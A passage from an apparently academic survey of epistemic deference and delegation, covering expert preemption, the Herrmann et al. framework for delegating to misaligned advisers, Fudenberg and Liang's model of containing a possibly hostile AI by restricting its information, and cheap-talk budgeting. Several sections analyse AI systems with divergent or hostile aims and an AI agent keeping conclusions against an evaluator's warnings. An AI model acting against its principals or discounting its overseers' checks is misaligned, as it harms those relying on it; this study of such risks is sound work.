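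Keren suggests that a layperson could make fewer errors than the expert by suspending judgement in some of the disagreements. That is true if suspending judgement never counts as an error, but suspending judgement does badly on ordinary measures of accuracy. In the example, the expert is right in 27 of the 34 disagreements, or about 79%. Suspending judgement, treated as a credence of 0.5, has a Brier score of 0.25, where lower is better. Copying the expert scores about 0.175 on average if the expert's confidence in each answer is 0.9.

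But a layperson who took account of both opinions and settled on 0.79 would do better still, scoring about 0.163. In this example, the track-record argument is right about which answers to give but slightly wrong about how confident to be. The layperson should always give the expert's answer, but with less confidence when their own judgement disagrees. This assumes that the layperson's mistakes are independent of the expert's, so that the layperson's opinion adds information to the expert's.

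### Evidence that the expert has not counted

Jäger retells a story from the philosopher Joseph Bocheński, who as a trainee pilot had to plan a long flight. After careful calculation, he decided to pass one point at 9,500 feet and continue to another. His instructor, who knew the route by heart, called the plan nonsense and told him to fly a different way, where 5,500 feet was enough. The instructor then took off without explaining, and Bocheński followed him. Jäger argues that the trainee may have had good reasons that the instructor had never considered.

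Suppose Bocheński had chosen the greater height because of a report of low cloud that his instructor had not seen. Under preemption, he would have to ignore the report. Adam Elga proposed a better rule for such cases, which is to believe what the expert *would* believe after learning one's extra evidence. If the fishing adviser lacked the deferrer's information, Elga's rule gives 0.93 instead of 0.9.

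Elga's rule is hard to follow without consulting the expert, because the layperson has to guess how the expert would respond to the new evidence. A trainee may not know whether low cloud matters on the other route. It is usually better to tell the expert about the evidence and defer to the revised opinion. The rule is also further from the total evidence view than it seems, because it takes account of the layperson's new evidence but not their own assessment of it.

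Preemptionists think that experts have normally taken the layperson's evidence into account already. Constantin and Grundmann argue in *Epistemic Authority: Preemption Through Undercutting Defeat* that an authority's belief typically gives a layperson reason to think that someone has evaluated the layperson's evidence better than the layperson has. This makes the belief an *undercutting defeater*, which is a reason to stop relying on some evidence but not evidence for the opposite conclusion. Grundmann illustrates this in *Preemptive Authority* with someone who sees red-looking widgets and then hears from a trustworthy colleague that red light is shining on them. The widgets may still be red, but their appearance is no longer a reason to think so.

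If an expert has already used a layperson's evidence, a layperson who adds it to the expert's opinion counts it twice. Suppose the expert's credence is 0.86, partly because of a fact that the layperson also knows. If the layperson were right to add that fact and move to 0.9, the expert should move to 0.9 as well. But the expert shouldn't become more confident merely because a layperson has noticed something the expert had already considered.

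Critics of preemption (replacing one's own reasons with an expert's opinion) point to cases in which the expert and the layperson already agree. In *Epistemic Authority, Preemptive Reasons, and Understanding* (2015), Jäger argues that preemption is especially problematic in these cases, because the layperson must drop reasons that the expert's agreement seems to support. Katherine Dormandy adds that an expert's belief and an independent reason together support a conclusion better than the expert's belief alone, which is true if the expert lacked that reason. Jäger thinks the reason adds something even when the expert shares it, because the layperson learns that an expert relies on it too. This may improve the layperson's opinion of the reason, but the expert's confidence in the conclusion should already reflect how good the reason is.

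So the answer depends largely on what the expert has already considered, which varies from case to case. Jäger distinguishes *uncompromising* opponents of preemption, who reject it in all cases, from *moderate* ones, who accept it in some, such as when the layperson has no idea about the answer and knows the expert to be highly reliable. He counts himself, Wright and Dormandy among the moderates, and Lackey among the uncompromising. But Lackey's stated conclusion in *To Preempt or Not to Preempt* is milder than this label suggests. It is that, as a general policy, people should neither always add an authority's reasons to their own nor always replace their own with them. The moderate position seems the most plausible of these, because it lets the answer depend on who has which evidence.

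The layperson may also doubt that the expert is the better judge. A simple way to allow for this doubt is to average the two opinions, weighting the expert's by the probability that the expert is superior. If the layperson is 95% sure of this, and the expert's credence is 0.9 and the layperson's is 0.6, the average is 0.95 × 0.9 + 0.05 × 0.6 = 0.885. The layperson's own opinion gets some weight unless they are certain that the expert is superior, so strictly speaking the total evidence view is right. But for a well-established expert, the result barely differs from the expert's opinion. The average makes sense only when the layperson has no evidence that the expert lacks. It always falls between the two opinions, so it could never produce the 0.93 of the fishing example.

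### Blind trust and outrageous claims

A standard objection to the preemption view concerns a trusted doctor who one day tells a patient to take 4,000 pills an hour. The patient should obviously refuse. But if the doctor's opinion has replaced all the patient's own reasons about medicine, it isn't clear what reason the patient would have left to refuse. Lackey concludes that the view leaves people unable to reject even absurd advice.

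Zagzebski replies that the patient is more certain that nobody should take so many pills than that the doctor is a reliable guide to health. The reply works best if preemption requires only that people not regard someone as the better judge of a question while refusing to defer to them on it. The patient can then meet the requirement by withdrawing trust. Suppose the patient was 99% sure that the doctor was the better judge of any medical claim, but thought there was only a one-in-a-million chance that taking 4,000 pills was right. The patient is then much more likely to have misjudged the doctor than to be wrong about the pills, and so should stop trusting the doctor on this question.

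Lackey's worry applies here too, since the patient seems to need the reasons that the doctor's opinion was supposed to replace. Preemptionists can answer that the patient may still use those reasons to judge the doctor, but not to reach a conclusion about the pills. This seems coherent, but it concedes a good deal, because the patient's own view of the pills still affects the decision by influencing whom the patient trusts.

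Grundmann rejects Zagzebski's solution in favor of a stricter one. He thinks an expert's opinion replaces only the layperson's reasons within the expert's field. The layperson can still reject the opinion because other experts disagree, because it contains a logical mistake, or because it implies something false in another field. The patient doesn't need medical knowledge to see that 4,000 pills an hour is more than one a second, and could also ask another doctor.

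Grundmann thinks laypeople with no such grounds should accept even claims that seem outrageous, because some of these are true. He asks readers to imagine a rope fitted tightly around the Earth's equator and then lengthened by 12 metres. Most people guess that the rope would still lie almost on the ground, but it would sit about 1.9 metres above the surface if raised evenly all the way round. (A circle's circumference is 2π times its radius, so 12 extra metres of rope add 12/(2π) metres to the radius, whatever the size of the planet.) A layperson who refused to believe this would be relying on an intuition that is unreliable here.

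Critics find this way of dividing up reasons too convenient. Constantin and Grundmann describe an astronomer who predicts that a comet will be visible on a certain evening, and a layperson who looks up at a clear sky and sees nothing. They say the layperson may rely on this observation because eyesight is at least as good a method as the astronomer's, so the question falls outside the astronomer's authority. Jäger objects that if the layperson had seen the comet, the astronomer would have lost authority by being proved right. This result is less strange if authority is limited to particular questions, since the astronomer would still be the authority on where the comet will be next month.

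Lackey also describes people who grew up among terrorists or white supremacists and choose their authorities by the standards they learned there. They may judge conscientiously that their leaders are the best guides to the truth, and so meet Zagzebski's condition. Jäger points out that such leaders are not authorities if the word applies only to people who are in fact better placed to know. That definition settles who counts as an authority, but identifying one is a separate problem, and someone inside the group has no easy way to do it.

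Lackey calls people with real expertise who exploit the trust it earns them "predatory experts". Jäger gives the example of Larry Nassar, the national medical coordinator for USA Gymnastics, who sexually abused at least 265 girls and young women. Such abuse seems to be the most serious practical objection to preemption, because a patient's own sense that something is wrong may be the only warning. In *Epistemic Authorities, Preemption and Predatory Behavior*, Hexsel defends a narrower version of preemption that allows people to rationally disagree with an authority in a limited range of cases.

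The same dispute has begun over AI systems. In *Epistemic Deference to AI*, Lange (2025) describes "AI Preemptionism", the view that users should replace their own reasons with the verdicts of a system that is reliably accurate in some field. Lange finds the view appealing but thinks it also faces the classic objections.

### When the weaker judge may hold its ground

The track-record argument assumes that the layperson cannot tell when the expert is wrong. *Can an AI Agent Be Epistemically Akratic?* (Agolli, 2026) examines what follows if an agent can tell, even imperfectly. In its main example, an AI agent reads a software library's code and concludes through sound reasoning that attackers could exploit one of its functions. An evaluator with an excellent record warns that investigations like this one are usually defective, but finds no particular error. The warning is wrong in this case,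 but the agent has no way of knowing that.

The code is *first-order evidence* about whether the function is safe, and the warning is *higher-order evidence* about whether the agent reasoned well. If the agent accepts the warning but keeps its conclusion, it holds a belief that it judges to be unjustified, which philosophers call *epistemic akrasia*.

Letting someone else settle whether one's belief is justified can be odd. Palmira, in *Expert Deference About The Epistemic and Its Metaepistemological Significance*, thinks it is fine when the other person knows more of the relevant facts or is less biased. It looks suspicious when two people can both see who is in a room and one still asks the other whether a third person *knows* how many people are there. The evaluator's record suggests that it has a real advantage, so the agent can't dismiss its warning on the grounds that deferring would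 be odd.

Philosophers disagree about what the agent should do:

- On *defeat* views, even a misleading warning removes the justification for the conclusion, so the agent should give the conclusion up. Otherwise it could dismiss any warning by citing the very conclusion in question.
- On the *right-reason* view, which Michael Titelbaum defends, the agent should keep the conclusion and give up the mistaken judgement about its own reasoning.
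- On *level-splitting* views, the code can justify the conclusion while the warning justifies the doubt, so the agent may rationally keep both.

A practical argument for yielding avoids this dispute. If the warnings are usually right and the agent cannot tell which ones are wrong, it will do better by always yielding than by never yielding. Agolli replies that some agents may have another option. In an invented example, a critic issues 100 warnings, of which 80 are right and 20 are wrong. The agent keeps its conclusion despite 15 of the wrong warnings and 5 of the right ones. Keeping a sound conclusion gains 1 point, keeping an unsound one loses 1, and giving one up scores 0.

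| Policy | Sound conclusions kept | Unsound conclusions kept | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always yield | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Never yield | 20 | 80 | −60 |
| Yield selectively | 15 | 5 | +10 |

The critic is right 80% of the time overall, but only 5 times out of 20 (25%) when the agent keeps its own view. A rule of always deferring to the critic would change what the agent does only in those 20 cases, so the critic's overall record cannot justify the rule.

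For this to work, the agent must respond to something that is much more common when a warning is wrong than when it is right. Here the agent resists 75% of the wrong warnings and 6.25% of the right ones, so it is 12 times as likely to resist a wrong one. Since right warnings are four times as common as wrong ones, the agent needs a ratio above 4 to gain anything. If it resisted 20 of the right warnings instead of 5, the ratio would be 3 and it would lose 5 overall. The required ratio also rises with the loss from keeping an unsound conclusion. If that loss were 5 instead of 1, the ratio would have to exceed 20, and the agent in the table should always yield.

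Most people probably cannot meet this condition. Maria Lasonen-Aarnio, whose work Agolli discusses, argues that people would have to be sensitive to errors they had failed to detect, which is "not normally humanly feasible". A strong feeling of being right is poor evidence of this sensitivity, since stubborn people have the same feeling.

The pattern of disagreement also doesn't show who has the capacity. Agolli constructs two groups of 1,000 warned conclusions in which the warnings are equally accurate and the agents keep 140 conclusions. Of those 140, 95 are sound in the first group and only 45 in the second. If the agents always yielded, those in the first group would lose 50 points and those in the second would gain 50. One could tell the groups apart using a record of past disagreements that someone has checked against the facts. An agent that relied on such a record would not be assuming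 that it was right in the case at hand.

Agolli thinks that AI systems may escape Lasonen-Aarnio's objection because, when they decide whether to keep a conclusion, they may use information that is unavailable to them when they judge their own reasoning. Agolli cites Orgad and colleagues, who found that a classifier trained on a language model's internal states detected the model's errors better than the model did when asked. In one test, the classifier scored 0.85 and the model 0.74, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Kumaran and colleagues found that a model's internal confidence predicted whether it would change its answer after contrary advice. But these studies concern whether answers are correct, and a correct answer can come from bad reasoning. Agolli acknowledges that no study has yet measured a signal of whether the reasoning is sound, so the argument shows that a system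 could work this way, but not that any current one does.

A critic can be useful even when its judgement should not be final. In another of Agolli's examples, the agent's judgement of its own reasoning is right about 920 of 1,000 warned conclusions. It rejects 101 of the conclusions that the agent keeps, of which 57 are sound and 44 are not. Reporting all 101 unchecked would gain 57 − 44 = 13, so giving them all up would be a mistake. If each check uses up 0.2 of the gain and reveals whether a conclusion is sound, checking all 101 and reporting only the sound ones gains more, 57 − 20.2 = 36.8. Only one of the 39 kept conclusions that the agent's judgement approves is unsound, so checking those would lose more than it saved.

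## Deferring to a better-informed agent with different aims

The track-record argument and total trust both concern how often an adviser is wrong, and by how much. A deferrer that hands over a decision also has to consider what the adviser wants. In the fishing example, the adviser on commission knew the conditions well but would have gone out regardless of them.

Herrmann and colleagues ask when it is worth delegating to a better-informed adviser with different aims. They have AI systems in mind, but their framework applies to any adviser. It covers the adviser's accuracy, its *alignment* (how closely its aims match the deferrer's) and its *reach* (the range of options and problems it can act on). The deferrer may be unsure about all of these, and should delegate if it expects to do better by delegating.

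The framework assumes that both parties maximise expected utility. Herrmann and colleagues concede that real AI systems may not, since their preferences can be inconsistent or change with the context. They argue that if delegating to a perfectly rational adviser is hard to justify, delegating to an erratic one must be harder. This argument seems fair for their negative result, discussed first below. Their positive results depend more on the assumption, because a deferrer has to predict what the adviser will choose.

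### Delegating every decision

Let u be the deferrer's utility function, and let P and V be the adviser's credences and utilities, whatever they turn out to be. From any set of acts 𝒜, the adviser takes the act B(𝒜) with the highest expected utility according to P and V. The deferrer *values* the adviser if, for every set 𝒜 and every act a in it,

$$\mathbb{E}_\pi\big(u(B(\mathcal{A}))\big) \ge \mathbb{E}_\pi\big(u(a)\big).$$

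This is the earlier definition of valuing an expert, except that the adviser now chooses by its own utilities. When the two share aims, it comes down to total trust. To see what it requires when they do not, write [ω] for the set of worlds in which the adviser has the same credences and utilities as in world ω. Learning [ω] means learning exactly what the adviser believes and wants. Herrmann and colleagues prove that the deferrer values the adviser if and only if, for every world ω and all acts a and b,

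$$\mathbb{E}_\pi(u(a) \mid [\omega]) > \mathbb{E}_\pi(u(b) \mid [\omega]) \;\Rightarrow\; \mathbb{E}_\omega(V_\omega(a)) > \mathbb{E}_\omega(V_\omega(b)).$$

In words, if learning the adviser's beliefs and aims would make the deferrer prefer one act to another, the adviser must prefer that act too. So if the adviser thinks X more probable than Y, the deferrer must think X at least as probable as Y after learning [ω].

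The proof uses four assumptions:

- *Clarity.* The adviser is certain of its own credences and utilities, so it is not a modest expert.
- *Richness.* For any two acts and any event, there is a further act that has the results of one if the event happens and of the other if it does not.
- *Constant acts.* There are two acts with guaranteed outcomes, and the deferrer prefers one outcome to the other.
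- *Stochastic choice.* If the adviser is indifferent between two acts, the deferrer gives some probability to its taking either.

Suppose that on learning [ω] the deferrer would prefer a, while the adviser would prefer b. Richness guarantees a decision between two acts that differ only in the worlds of [ω], where one has the results of a and the other those of b. Whenever [ω] is true, the adviser picks the act that the deferrer would consider worse, and otherwise the choice makes no difference. The deferrer would therefore do better to choose for itself. The argument for the converse is similar to Good's theorem. If the adviser always picks an act that the deferrer would have been happy with after learning [ω], letting the adviser pick is as good for the deferrer as learning [ω] before choosing.

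In the fishing trip example, suppose the adviser has taken the deferrer's information into account, so it puts the probability of good conditions at about 0.93 or 0.14, and a boatyard pays it 0.3 each time the deferrer goes out. On the usual trip this commission is harmless, because when the adviser thinks conditions are bad, the trip has an expected value of about −0.71, which 0.3 does not outweigh. Delegating is therefore still worth 0.5.

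A different trip gains 5 in good conditions and loses 1 in bad ones, but is available only when the adviser thinks conditions are bad. Its expected value on those days is 5/7 − 6/7, or about −0.14. The commission raises the adviser's own expected payoff to 0.16, so the adviser goes. Such days come up 42% of the time, so the deferrer loses 0.06 on average by delegating this decision and would lose nothing by refusing the trip in advance. A smaller commission would not solve the problem, because the adviser would still take any trip whose expected loss was smaller than the commission.

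Differences in belief cause the same problem. If payoffs can be of any size, the adviser's credences must match those the deferrer would have on learning [ω], because otherwise the two would disagree about whether to buy a bet priced between their credences. Different attitudes to risk usually rule out universal delegation too, but they don't matter if the adviser knows exactly what each act will lead to. No risk remains in that case, so the adviser only has to rank outcomes as the deferrer does. An adviser paid on commission would still fail, because its ranking would depend partly on what it earns.

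Herrmann and colleagues think this result helps explain why full automation might be unwise even with capable AI systems. The result is a good argument against giving anyone a permanent and unlimited power of attorney, but a much weaker argument against giving a temporary or limited one. This is because it depends on contrived decisions that a deferrer may never face, like the trip that is available only on bad days.

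### Delegating some decisions

Their example of a limited class of decisions uses the underconfident forecaster from the discussion of local trust, whose credence in rain is 0.6 when it will rain and 0.4 when it won't. The deferrer starts with a credence of 0.5 and faces only decisions about whether to buy a ticket that pays 1 if it rains.

| Price of the ticket | Deferrer alone | Forecaster decides | Expected gain from delegating |
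|---|---|---|---|
| Below 0.40 | buys | buys | 0 |
| 0.40 to 0.50 | buys | buys only if it will rain | 0.20 to 0.25 |
| 0.50 to 0.60 | declines | buys only if it will rain | 0.25 to 0.20 |
| Above 0.60 | declines | declines | 0 |

Delegating is never worse than deciding alone, and it is much better at intermediate prices. The theorem's condition still fails, because the deferrer and the forecaster would disagree about a ticket priced at 0.90 if the deferrer learned that the forecaster's credence was 0.6. That disagreement could do harm if someone offered the ticket only when the forecaster's credence was 0.6, but that cannot happen here.

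This example shows that delegation can survive a difference in beliefs, but the forecaster and the deferrer have the same aims. Herrmann and colleagues make this clearer in their July 2026 version, which calls the example a case of epistemic disagreement. To add a difference in aims, suppose the ticket seller pays the forecaster a commission of 0.1 on every sale. The forecaster now buys every ticket priced up to 0.50, as the deferrer would anyway, and buys tickets priced between 0.50 and 0.70 only if it will rain. The deferrer still does at least as well at every price as it would alone.

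With a commission of 0.2, the forecaster buys every ticket up to 0.60, and the deferrer loses up to 0.1 on those priced above 0.50. If all prices from 0 to 1 are equally likely, the forecaster's good purchases between 0.60 and 0.80 more than make up for this. Deciding alone is then worth 0.125 per ticket on average. Delegating is worth 0.170 with no commission, 0.165 with a commission of 0.1 and 0.150 with one of 0.2. At 0.3, it is worth the same as deciding alone. A deferrer willing to accept some bad purchases can therefore tolerate a fairly large bias.

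### A biased expert and an expensive one

Herrmann and colleagues also work through examples in which Alice, the deferrer, can open a box or leave it shut. In one, the box contains −5, 3 or 8 with equal probability, and leaving it shut gives her 0. Acting alone, Alice would always open it and get 2 on average.

Bob knows more than Alice because, before choosing, he learns one of the two values that the box does *not* contain. But he has a bias that Alice cannot observe. Opening the box is equally likely to give him a private bonus of 4 or a private penalty of 3. The table shows what he does in each case, and what he would do with no bias.

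| Value Bob rules out | Average of the other two | No bias | Bonus of 4 | Cost of 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −5 | 5.5 | opens | opens | opens |
| 3 | 1.5 | opens | opens | leaves shut |
| 8 | −1 | leaves shut | opens | leaves shut |
| Alice's expected payoff | | 28/12 | 24/12 | 22/12 |

Since the two biases are equally likely, delegating to Bob is worth 23/12. His information would raise Alice's payoff by 4/12, but his bias would lower it by 5/12, so she should decide for herself. She should instead delegate if she thinks there is more than a one-in-five chance that Bob has no bias, and the two biases are otherwise equally likely.

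Herrmann and colleagues also advise Alice to keep the decision. They give Bob's gains as 32/12, but the correct figure is 33/12 if gains come only from boxes he rightly opens, or 43/12 if they also include the losses he avoids by leaving a box shut, as in their appendix. Neither correction changes the advice.

A bias does harm only if it changes what the adviser does. Nothing in this example is close enough to breaking even for a small bias to change Bob's choices. With any private bonus below 1, or private cost below 1.5, he would choose as if he had no bias, and Alice would get the full 28/12. A bias that would rule out universal delegation may therefore not matter for a particular job.

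Their conclusion is wrong in another example, where Bob, the expert, charges Alice a $50 fee. The box contains −400, 25, 100 or 225 dollars, with equal probability. Opening it has an expected value of −$12.50, so Alice alone would leave it shut and get $0. Bob again rules out one wrong value before deciding. His utility for a gain is the square root of the amount, and for a loss it is minus the square root of the amount lost, so the four values are worth −20, 5, 10 and 15 to him.

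Bob opens the box if he has ruled out −400, and Alice then gets about $116.67 on average. He also opens it if he has ruled out 25, because −20 + 10 + 15 is positive, and she then loses $25 on average. He leaves it shut if he has ruled out 225. If he has ruled out 100, he is indifferent, and Herrmann and colleagues assume he leaves it shut. Before the fee, delegating is worth (116.67 − 25)/4, or about $22.92, to Alice. If she pays $50 every time she delegates, she loses about $27 on average. If she pays only when he opens the box, she still loses about $2, so she should keep the decision in either case.

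Herrmann and colleagues conclude that Alice should delegate, but their main comparison leaves out the fee. They would be right if delegating were free, and she should still delegate at any fee below $22.92 per delegation.

They credit this benefit to Bob's risk aversion, which they think protects Alice from the −400, but it comes from what Bob knows, despite his attitude to risk. Taking square roots shrinks large losses as well as large gains, so Bob is more willing to risk the −400 than Alice would want. With the same information and Alice's utilities, he would open the box only after ruling out −400, and delegating would be worth $29.17 before the fee.

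### When the adviser can reach other problems

In these examples, Alice and Bob face the same box. But an adviser with greater reach may face different problems from the deferrer, which can make delegation worthwhile even when the adviser knows no more. In another example from Herrmann and colleagues, Alice and Bob have the same beliefs and aims, and each opens a box if its expected value is at least 0. Alice is equally likely to meet any of the first three boxes below, and Bob is equally likely to meet any of the five.

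| Contents, equally likely | Expected value if opened | What both would do | Who can reach it |
|---|---|---|---|
| −6, 3, 9 | 2 | open | both |
| −8, −4, 12 | 0 | open | both |
| −10, 2, 3 | −1.67 | leave shut | both |
| 1, 2, 3, 4 | 2.5 | open | Bob only |
| 5, 5, 5 | 5 | open | Bob only |

Alice averages (2 + 0 + 0)/3, or about 0.67 per problem. Bob averages (2 + 0 + 0 + 2.5 + 5)/5 = 1.9. Delegating therefore gains her about 1.23, so she would benefit from hiring him at any fee below that. Bob is worth hiring even though he makes no better decisions than Alice does, because he has access to better decision problems. A broker with access to a closed market is in much the same position.

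Herrmann and colleagues compare Alice and Bob with a *net score* instead of the average payoff. They start from the measure behind Molinari's proof about accuracy, which Konek (2023), in *Evaluating Imprecise Forecasts*, devised. In symbols, the loss from wrongly accepting or refusing gambles is

$$\mathcal{L}^\mu(D) = \sum_\omega \pi(\omega)\int_{\text{errors of } D \text{ in } \omega} |g_\omega|\,d\mu(g).$$

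Here D is the set of gambles that someone would accept, g<sub>ω</sub> is what gamble g pays in world ω, and μ gives the probability of meeting each gamble. The loss is how far someone falls short of a perfect decision-maker, so of two people facing the same gambles, the one with the lower loss has the higher expected payoff. Konek proved that accepting exactly the gambles with a non-negative expected payoff minimises the loss when penalties are proportional to the amounts at stake.

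The loss is not enough when people face different gambles, because someone with better opportunities also has more to miss. Herrmann and colleagues therefore subtract the gains on gambles rightly accepted, written 𝒢:

$$\mathcal{S}^\mu(D) = \mathcal{L}^\mu(D) - \mathcal{G}^\mu(D).$$

The proposed rule is to delegate if the adviser's score is no higher than the deferrer's. But the score counts gains twice and losses only once, which makes it too favourable to gambling. A missed gain counts as a loss, so collecting a gain already lowers the loss, and the score then subtracts the gain again.

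The fishing trip shows that this can reverse a decision. If the deferrer's credence in good conditions is only 0.4, going out loses 0.2 on average. Going out has a loss of 0.6 and a gain of 0.4, so its net score, loss minus gain, is 0.2. Staying at home has a loss of 0.4 and no gain, so its score is 0.4. Going out gets the lower score even though it is the worse choice.

In the example with five boxes, the net score ranks Alice and Bob correctly, at −0.11 and −1.57. But the gap between the scores, 1.46, is larger than the 1.23 that Alice actually gains. If she treated the gap as the most she should pay, she might accept a fee of 1.40, which would leave her with 0.5 instead of the 0.67 she could make alone. Comparing the expected payoffs directly, counting each person's own problems and any fee, is simpler and safer. The framework's main idea, that reach can make up for other faults, does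 not depend on the score.

### The danger in reach

An adviser's greater reach helps the deferrer only if the adviser uses it well. Suppose Bob can also reach a sixth box, which would cost Alice 10 on average, and someone pays him 20 to open it. If all six are equally likely, Alice now averages (9.5 − 10)/6, or about −0.08, which is worse than deciding alone. Bob's aims could have been just as bad before, but he couldn't act on them when he could reach only the first five boxes. A deferrer that was satisfied with an adviser may therefore need to reconsider when the adviser gains new powers, even if the adviser hasn't otherwise changed.

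Delegating can be more dangerous than the box example suggests, because Bob can always leave a box shut and lose nothing, while real problems may not offer that option. Herrmann and colleagues mention that an AI system could create new situations for people, such as high-stakes automated negotiations. If those situations are bad enough, delegating can be a mistake even when the deferrer would rather have the adviser handle any one of them than handle it itself.

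They also point out that reach can outweigh extreme misalignment. Delegating to an adviser that is trying to hurt the deferrer would still benefit the deferrer if the adviser's worst option were better for the deferrer than the deferrer's own best option. This is true but seldom useful, because the adviser's options usually include doing nothing. With the original five boxes, a hostile Bob could choose to open only the third and leave Alice with an average of −0.33.

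A deferrer that is unsure about an adviser could test it by delegating to it repeatedly. Herrmann and colleagues suggest treating this as a *bandit problem*, in which one learns which of several options works best by trying them and gradually favouring the better ones. In preliminary simulations, a standard bandit algorithm settled on the right policy.

Small differences between policies take a long time to detect, however. Alice would need to see about 27,000 boxes under each policy before the difference of 1/12 in the first box example clearly stood out from chance. The delay matters little there, because the wrong policy is only slightly worse, but it matters more when an adviser does well on ordinary problems and causes a disaster on a rare one. Herrmann and colleagues agree that trial and error becomes less useful as the stakes rise.

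Another approach is to limit what the adviser can do. In *Friend or Foe*, Fudenberg and Liang (2026) study an AI system that chooses which patients to treat and may be either fully aligned with its designer or trying to do as much harm as possible. As in the fishing example, treatment is worth 1 if it helps and −1 if it harms. The designer knows what share of each group of patients would benefit, but not which patients. The designer can fix the share that the system treats and restrict the information it sees.

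Suppose that treatment would benefit 60% of patients (+1 each) and harm the other 40% (−1 each), so treating everyone yields an average payoff of 0.2 per patient. If a system has unrestricted information and must treat exactly 60% of patients, an aligned system treats those who would benefit, for a payoff of 0.6. A hostile system treats the 40% who would be harmed and only 20% who would benefit, for a payoff of −0.2. Compared with treating everyone, the designer gains 0.4 if the system is aligned and loses 0.4 if it is hostile. Fudenberg and Liang prove that, with unrestricted information, the best available trade-offs always have this form, with each unit of possible gain matched by a unit of possible loss. The same information lets a system identify both the patients it can help and those it can harm. If the share to treat were not fixed, a hostile system would treat only the 40% who would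 be harmed, for a payoff of −0.4.

Restricting information can improve the trade-off, but only if the restriction is lopsided. In one of the paper's examples, 4/9 of a group would benefit from treatment, so a designer acting alone would treat no one and get a payoff of 0. Instead, the designer allows information that might show a patient is certain to benefit, but none that could put any patient's chance of benefiting below 1/3, and tells the system to treat one patient in six. The payoff is 1/6 at best, if everyone treated benefits, and −1/18 at worst, if only a third of them do, so the possible gain is now three times the possible loss.

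This protection works best for groups in which treatment is close to an even bet. The limit on bad news cannot be stricter than the group's average, since some patients must be at or below it. When 4/9 would benefit, the strictest limits can reduce the possible loss to close to a ninth of the possible gain, although the gain also shrinks. When only one in ten would benefit, the possible loss is more than four fifths of the possible gain, whatever the limit. A designer that grows more worried about hostility should therefore first take back decisions about groups in which few would benefit, even though these are where an aligned system would find the few patients the designer would miss by treating no one.

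## Asking for advice or handing over the decision

A deferrer with a biased adviser can let the adviser decide, do without it, or ask what it knows and then decide for itself. Economists have found that asking is often worse than delegating, because an adviser with its own aims chooses what to say according to how the deferrer will respond. Good's theorem would make asking at least as good as delegating, but only if advice were an observation with fixed probabilities.

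### Why a biased adviser is vague

Suppose a director has to set a division's budget. The division needs some amount θ, equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1 million, and only its manager knows how much. The director wants the budget y to match the need and loses (y − θ)², so one large error is worse than several small ones that add up to the same amount. The manager wants b more than the division needs and loses (y − θ − b)². The director knows this bias b. The manager's report is *cheap talk*, meaning that the manager loses nothing by sending it and the director cannot verify it.

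If b is 0.1 and the director believes the reports, a manager whose division needs 0.4 will report 0.5. If the director expects this and subtracts 0.1 from every report, the manager will report 0.6. The manager can offset any correction by inflating the report further, so exact reports are never credible.

Vague reports can still be credible. Crawford and Sobel (1982), in *Strategic Information Transmission*, proved that in equilibrium, where neither party can do better by changing its own behaviour alone, the adviser in effect reports only which of several intervals contains the truth. When b is 0.1, the manager can say "low" for needs below 0.3 and "high" for the rest, and the director responds with the middle of the interval, 0.15 or 0.65. A manager whose division needs 0.25 would like to exaggerate slightly and get 0.35. But saying "high" would overshoot that by 0.3, while saying "low"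 falls short by only 0.2, so the manager honestly says "low".

To find the intervals in general, call the points that separate them m<sub>1</sub>, m<sub>2</sub> and so on, with m<sub>0</sub> = 0 and m<sub>N</sub> = 1. A manager whose division needs exactly m<sub>i</sub> must be indifferent between reporting the interval below and the interval above. The manager's favourite budget, m<sub>i</sub> + b, must therefore be halfway between the two budgets that those reports would bring:

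$$m_i + b = \frac{1}{2}\left(\frac{m_{i-1}+m_i}{2} + \frac{m_i+m_{i+1}}{2}\right).$$

Rearranging gives

$$m_{i+1} - m_i = (m_i - m_{i-1}) + 4b.$$

Each interval is 4b longer than the one below it, so a manager who wants too much is least precise about large needs. If the first interval has length ℓ, the N intervals have a total length of Nℓ + 2N(N−1)b, which must equal 1. Since ℓ must be positive, N intervals are possible only if 2N(N−1)b is below 1. A bias of 0.05 allows three intervals, with lengths of about 0.13, 0.33 and 0.53. Once the bias reaches 0.25, only one interval is possible, and the manager's reports carry no information.

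The words used in a report don't matter. Dean (2017) remarks in the lecture notes *Cheap Talk* that the adviser could use the names of football teams. A "babbling" equilibrium also always exists, in which the director ignores every report and the manager therefore has no reason to make reports informative. Comparisons usually assume the equilibrium with the most intervals, because both parties prefer it before the manager learns the need. They agree because the manager's average loss is always the director's plus b², so more informative reports help both equally.

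### Three ways to set the budget

A director who decides alone should choose 0.5, which gives an average loss of 1/12. A manager with full control always chooses θ + b, so delegating costs the director b² every time. If the director asks and then decides, an interval of length ℓ leaves an average squared error of ℓ²/12. Averaging over the N intervals gives

$$\frac{1}{12N^2} + \frac{b^2(N^2-1)}{3}.$$

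The first term is what the director would lose if the intervals were equal, and the second is the extra loss because they are unequal.

| Bias b | Intervals N | Deciding alone | Asking | Delegating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 3 | 0.083 | 0.016 | 0.0025 |
| 0.1 | 2 | 0.083 | 0.031 | 0.01 |
| 0.25 | 1 | 0.083 | 0.083 | 0.0625 |
| 0.3 | 1 | 0.083 | 0.083 | 0.09 |

Delegating beats asking whenever asking would yield any information. With two intervals, the second term of the formula is exactly b², which is the loss from delegating, so the loss from asking is 1/48 higher. With three or more, the second term alone is larger than b². Delegating is also better than deciding alone as long as b² is below 1/12, that is, while the bias is below about 0.289.

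Asking for advice compares worst with delegating when the manager is almost perfectly loyal. With a bias of 0.01, the manager's advice can distinguish only seven intervals, and the director loses 0.0033 on average, about 33 times the loss from delegating.

Dessein (2002), in *Authority and Communication in Organizations*, showed more generally that a decision-maker should delegate to a better-informed agent instead of asking for advice, as long as the conflict between them is not too large relative to the decision-maker's uncertainty. If the director already knew that the need was between 0.4 and 0.6, for example, delegating would be better than asking only for a bias below about 0.058. In a 2000 working paper, Dessein added that the benefit depends on the decision-maker's attitude to risk. Delegating replaces occasional large errors with a steady small one, which appeals most to someone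 who especially dislikes large errors. If the director's loss were the size of the error instead of its square, delegating would stop being better than asking at a bias of 0.25.

Asking the manager for a request and promising to approve it doesn't get the director the same result as delegating, because the director will want to break the promise. If a manager with a bias of 0.1 honestly requests 0.5, the director knows that the division needs 0.4 and will want to cut the budget. A manager who expects this won't make the honest request. Liang, in *Transfer of Authority within Bureaucracy*, describes delegation as a commitment to rubber-stamp recommendations. This commitment is valuable to the director because the director can't go back on it.

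### When the bias is too large for full delegation

With a bias of 0.3, the director gains nothing by asking and does worse by delegating than by deciding alone. Several other arrangements still let the director benefit from what the manager knows.

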